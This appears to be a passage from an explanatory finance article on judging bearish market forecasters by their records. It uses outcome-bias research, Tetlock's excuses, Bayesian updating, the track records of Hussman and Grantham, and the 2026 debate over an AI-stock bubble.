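Another of the 1988 experiments is more like investing. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, and he learned how the gamble turned out whichever option he chose. Students rated his decision on a scale from −30 to 30.

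| Choice | Result of the gamble | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Took the gamble | Won $300 | 7.5 |
| Took the gamble | Won nothing | −6.5 |
| Took the $200 | Would have won $300 | 9.3 |
| Took the $200 | Would have won nothing | 15.1 |

Across all the gambles, people who took the risk were rated about 10 points higher if it turned out well, and people who played safe were rated about 5 points higher if the gamble they had declined turned out badly. Missed gains therefore affected ratings about half as much as actual results. Judges may go easier on a bear whose clients missed a gain by staying in cash than on an analyst whose clients lost the same amount.

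Baron and Hershey pointed out that outcomes are fair evidence when the decision-maker knew things the judge doesn't, or when a series of similar decisions can show whether the assumed odds were right. Both conditions usually hold for market forecasters. Nobody can look up the true chance of a crash, so ignoring a forecaster's results would mean taking their odds on trust.

### Seven excuses

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts about politics and economics from 284 experts and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He also asked experts to explain their failed forecasts and sorted their defences into seven kinds. The market versions of these defences and the tests below are illustrations that do not come from Tetlock.

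| Excuse | How a market forecaster might put it | When it is fair |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions never arose | "I said shares would fall if interest rates rose" | The condition was in the original forecast |
| An outside shock intervened | "The central bank rescued the market" | Rescues weren't already a normal response to falling prices |
| It almost happened | "Shares did fall 25% in 2022" | The forecaster also admits when a success was a near miss |
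| Just off on timing | "The crash is still coming" | The forecaster gives a new date, and followers can still come out ahead |
| Nobody can predict such things | "Markets are unpredictable" | The forecaster takes no credit for past successes |
| It was the right mistake to make | "Better to warn too soon than too late" | The forecaster said so beforehand |
| Unlikely things happen | "I only said 70%" | About seven in ten of the forecaster's 70% calls come true |

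Any of these can be true, but Tetlock's experts used them mainly when they had been wrong. Those whose forecasts came true rarely said they had been lucky or had nearly been wrong. Experts whose forecasts failed also changed their minds much less than their own earlier estimates implied they should.

Bears' most common defence is that they were "just off on timing." This is reasonable if they claimed only that a share was overvalued, since a share can be worth $50 for years while it trades at $100. But it is a poor defence of advice to sell now, because that advice is partly a claim about timing.

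### People who called the last crash

A forecaster who has been wrong for years often has one famous success, which is why people still listen. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), by Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, argues that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment.

Extreme events are rare, so someone who weighs all the evidence seldom predicts one. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* quotes Fang's explanation that people who "overreact to signals" are more likely to make such predictions. Suppose an extreme event happens in 10 quarters out of 100. A reckless forecaster with no insight predicts an extreme event for 40 of those quarters and will be right about four times. A careful forecaster makes two such predictions and is right once. The reckless forecaster has more correct predictions to cite but was wrong in about 42 quarters, counting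 the six events that went unpredicted, compared with ten for the careful forecaster.

Denrell and Fang looked for this pattern in quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation from a *Wall Street Journal* survey. In *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) reported that the analyst who correctly predicted the largest number of unusual outcomes (six) had the worst overall record, missing by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. The economist Sung Won Sohn beat everyone in the last period by forecasting high inflation, after hearing that a jeans maker couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two periods before that, he ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

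The evidence is narrower than the conclusion. A critic on the blog Daily Speculations objected that the data cover only three years, from mid-2002 to mid-2005, and suspected that the period was chosen selectively. The fact that one analyst had the worst record also proves little by itself. But laboratory experiments and a formal model gave the same result, and the logic doesn't depend on the period.

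Denrell's interviewer raised a better objection, that a single hit in the stock market can pay for many misses. An option buyer who loses $1 a year for nine years and makes $20 in the tenth is right only once but ends up $11 ahead. Denrell answered that people who rely heavily on a forecaster who had such a hit probably won't come out ahead. Whether he is right about a particular bear depends on how much the misses cost, so the bear's fund returns are more useful than a list of hits.

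### How much a quiet year counts

Each year without a crash is evidence against a warning, and one can work out how much. The odds of a bubble are the chance that there is one divided by the chance that there isn't. After a year without a crash, the odds change like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance of a quiet year in a bubble ÷ chance of a quiet year without one)

If crashes come in 30% of bubble years and 10% of ordinary years, each year without a crash multiplies the odds of a bubble by 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.78. Five such years multiply the odds by (0.7 ÷ 0.9)⁵, or about 0.28. Someone who started at even odds should then think the chance of a bubble is 0.28 ÷ 1.28, or about 22%.

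The 30% rate is plausible. Of the 40 industries that Greenwood and colleagues found had soared, 21 crashed within two years, or about 31% a year. A different rate would change the answer considerably.

| Yearly chance of a crash in a bubble | Yearly chance otherwise | Chance of a bubble after five quiet years | Quiet years until it falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 4 |
| 30% | 10% | 22% | 9 |
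| 20% | 10% | 36% | 19 |
| 15% | 10% | 43% | 39 |

All the rows start at 50%. After five quiet years at the 30% rate, someone who began at 90% would still be at 72%, while someone who began at 20% would be below 7%. They would still disagree even though both had updated correctly.

Patience with a bear is therefore reasonable if bubbles burst slowly. But a bear who uses that defence weakens the warning, because it implies a lower chance of a crash in any given year. Suppose a crash means a 40% fall. Raising its yearly chance from 10% to 30% lowers a shareholder's expected return by roughly 8 points a year, which is a reason to sell because American shares have beaten Treasury bills by only 6.8 points a year since 1926. Raising it to 15% lowers the return by about 2 points, which isn't. It is hard for a forecaster to justify both asking for decades of patience and telling people to get out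 of the market.

Bubbles may also become more likely to burst as they age. If the yearly chance of a crash rises from 5% to 10%, 20%, 30% and then 40%, five years without a crash leave a 33% chance of a bubble rather than 22%. The calculation also ignores changes in prices and profits over those years. If prices doubled and profits didn't grow, a bubble is more likely than the table shows. If profits grew faster than prices, it is less likely.

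A crash in the sixth year multiplies the odds by 0.3 ÷ 0.1 = 3. That raises the probability that the bear is right from 22% to 46%, slightly below where it started. At these rates, one crash makes up for a little more than four quiet years, so a forecaster who warns of a bubble for a decade and then sees a crash has not been proved right.

### John Hussman

John Hussman deserves credit for two large successes. On 7 March 2000, three days before the Nasdaq peaked, he wrote that normal valuations would require technology shares to fall 83%. The Nasdaq 100 then fell 83%. He was also bearish before the financial crisis, and his Strategic Growth Fund lost only about 9% in 2008, when the S&P 500 lost 37%.

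The figures below are rounded, include dividends and start when the fund opened in July 2000, a flattering date for a bear.

| Date | $10,000 in Hussman's fund | $10,000 in the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| End of 2008 | $20,000 | $7,200 |
| End of 2017 | $11,000 | $26,000 |

The fund lost nearly half its value over nine years of rising prices, and it hasn't come close to its 2008 level since. That loss matters more than the gains it missed. Cash would have earned a little over those years, so the fund's hedges against a falling market must have caused much of the loss.

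Hussman's February 2011 commentary is a good test because he gave reasons. He described the market as "overvalued, overbought, overbullish" at a time of rising interest rates. Over the next ten years the S&P 500 returned more than 13% a year. There has been no crash as deep as 40% in the 15 years since the commentary. If the yearly chance of such a crash is 30% in a bubble and 10% otherwise, that record would cut an even chance that 2011 was a bubble to about 2%. With yearly chances of 15% and 10%, it would cut it to about 30%.

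A better defence is that Hussman's estimates of value and his warnings of a fall are separate claims. He wrote in the same commentary that at the 1937 peak his method would have projected a return of about 6% a year over the next decade, yet the market lost half its value within a year. By his own account the method can miss an imminent crash, and there is no reason to expect it to be better at predicting when one will happen.

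Hussman did change his approach. He came to think that his combination of warning signs had stopped working while the Federal Reserve held interest rates near zero, and he began to require evidence that investors were turning cautious. In Tetlock's terms, he was using an outside shock as an excuse, but he also changed his rule. His record has not recovered. A reader could still use his work to estimate what shares might return over a decade, with a wide margin of error, but following his fund since 2009 has been expensive.

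### Jeremy Grantham

Jeremy Grantham, who co-founded the investment firm GMO, has a better claim to having been early. GMO had sold its Japanese shares by 1987, more than two years before that market peaked, and the market later fell well below its 1987 level. GMO also avoided expensive American growth shares in the late 1990s and lost many clients as a result. At the end of 1999 it forecast that shares in large American companies would lose money after inflation over the next ten years, and they did. Grantham also turned bullish close to the market's low. On 10 March 2009, one day after it, he published an essay urging frightened investors to put their cash back into shares.

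GMO's caution was later wrong for longer than the limit in the table of tolerable waits. At the end of 2013, GMO forecast that large American shares would lose value after inflation over the next seven years. They gained about 11% a year instead.

Grantham has made two recent forecasts that were specific enough to check.

- In January 2021, with the S&P 500 at about 3,730, he called the market an epic bubble and guessed that it would last no later than early that summer. It kept rising until January 2022, when it was 29% higher.
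- In January 2022, with the index at about 4,480, he suggested that it could fall to about 2,500. It bottomed at 3,577 that October, 43% above his figure.

The first forecast missed its date, but someone who sold when it was made could have bought back about 4% lower in October 2022, or at nearly the same price after counting missed dividends. Many of the most speculative shares had lost well over half their value by then. For a few weeks, the forecast looked early but roughly right. Anyone who waited for the index to fall to 2,500 missed the recovery. From its level at the end of 2025, the index would have to fall 46% to return to its January 2021 level.

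Readers should weigh Grantham's low score in CXO Advisory's recent grading before acting on his next warning. His forecasts for whole decades have been better, with a few clear successes and at least one bad miss, but there are too few independent cases to tell whether he has skill.

Hussman and Grantham both made more than one correct call, but Denrell said that even two successful bold predictions are more likely a fluke than a sign of competence. That seems too harsh on Grantham, who changed from bear to bull at the right moment, which a forecaster who always predicted disaster could not have done.

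### Warnings about AI shares

Since 2025, people have had the same argument about companies that build or supply artificial intelligence. Fortune (2025) reported in November that Nvidia's Jensen Huang saw no bubble and that Amazon's Jeff Bezos thought there probably was one. OpenAI's Sam Altman expected that some investors would "lose a lot of money". Some investors lose a lot of money in any market, so Altman's prediction is almost certain to come true and deserves little credit if it does.

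Lamont's view is the most useful to follow, because he set out his signs of a bubble before they appeared. Acadian's *We are Not in an AI Bubble* lists four: unreasonably high prices, many investors who think prices are too high but will rise further, companies selling unusual amounts of new stock, and a rush of new investors. In Fortune (2026) he said three were present at the start of the year. The missing one was heavy selling of new stock, which he treats as a sign that company managers, the "smart money", think their shares are overpriced.

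In June 2026 Lamont grew more worried. He measured how widely returns varied across shares around the world in each month. May and April 2026 had the third and fourth widest spreads of 377 months, behind only December 1999 and February 2000. Press coverage, such as Lichtenberg's *The economist who said 'no bubble' just sounded the alarm* (2026), made this sound like a change of mind. But in Acadian's *The whirlwind is upon us* (2026), Lamont called this spread a minor symptom and left open whether prices were moving away from true value or towards it.

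Lamont's view changed firmly in November, when he put the chance that the American market was already in an AI bubble at 70%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*. Companies had issued a net $2.4 trillion of stock in twelve months, after buying back a net $69 billion the year before. Almost all of that issuance came from SpaceX, which went public in June and which Lamont's method counts at its full market value of $2.2 trillion. Without it, net issuance was $192 billion, only about a quarter of one percent of the market's value. Lamont said that one company isn't enough to make a wave, and he wasn't sure whether firms were selling because shares were expensive or because they needed money for data centres.

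He also told Lichtenberg that his conditions for being certain included a successful IPO by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and a wave of smaller IPOs, perhaps five a week, as in 2021. Anthropic went public the next day in the largest IPO ever, according to the Associated Press (November 2026) in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The shares slipped below their offer price within a week but were about 45% above it by 4 December, Fortune (December 2026) reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*.

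Other warnings are harder to score. Michael Burry and Steve Eisman, who became famous for betting against American mortgages before 2008, are among the doubters. Burry bought puts on leading AI companies in late 2025, and Lamont observed that this was a bet on how fast a bubble would burst as well as on whether there was one. In June 2026 Burry was "tempted" to bet against SpaceX but held back, according to *Michael Burry is ‘tempted’ to short Elon Musk’s SpaceX* (Pringle, 2026). Eisman argued in Fortune (2026) that AI companies must keep raising money from investors and that customers switch easily between them. Both points could be true without the shares falling soon. According to the blog econjared in mid-2026, there was an AI bubble and nobody could say when it would pop.

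On the other side, Axios' *SpaceX's arrival heralds a wave of new stock* (2026) quotes Goldman Sachs analysts who said that record share sales would "not derail the bull market in 2026". That forecast covers a specific year, so readers can judge it at the end of December, whatever happens in 2027.

O’Mahony (2026), in *The bigger risk may be an earnings bubble*, notes that technology companies' profits have grown so quickly that their shares have become cheaper relative to earnings. This is the best argument against the comparison with 1999, provided the profits last. Lamont doubts that they will grow as fast as people expect. He calculates, in Lichtenberg (2026), *‘Yet another way in which 2026 is looking like 1999’*, that analysts have forecast earnings growth of about 13% a year for S&P 500 companies since 1985, while actual growth has been about 7%. Over five years, that gap leaves profits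 24% below the forecast.

These disagreements suggest evidence to watch for.

| Question | Would support a bubble | Would count against one |
|---|---|---|
| Did profits arrive? | Earnings fall well short of the forecasts made in 2026 | Earnings meet or beat them for several years |
| What happened to the big winners of spring 2026, such as the memory-chip maker Micron? | They give back their gains relative to the market | They keep them |
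| Who sold shares? | Hundreds of small companies go public, then do badly | Share sales stay limited to a few companies that earn a good return on the money |
| Did prices fall sharply? | A fall of 40% or more in AI shares by late 2028 | Several years without one |

Lamont's 70% is his estimate of the chance that the market is in a bubble, not the chance that it will crash. If a bubble has a 30% chance of bursting each year and an ordinary market has a 10% chance of crashing, his estimate implies about a 24% chance of a crash within one year and 41% within two. Even if his estimate were right, it would be more likely than not that no crash happens by late 2028. At the same rates, a crash in the first year should raise his estimate to about 88%, and a first year without one should lower it to about 64%. After four years without a crash, he should think a bubble slightly less likely than not.
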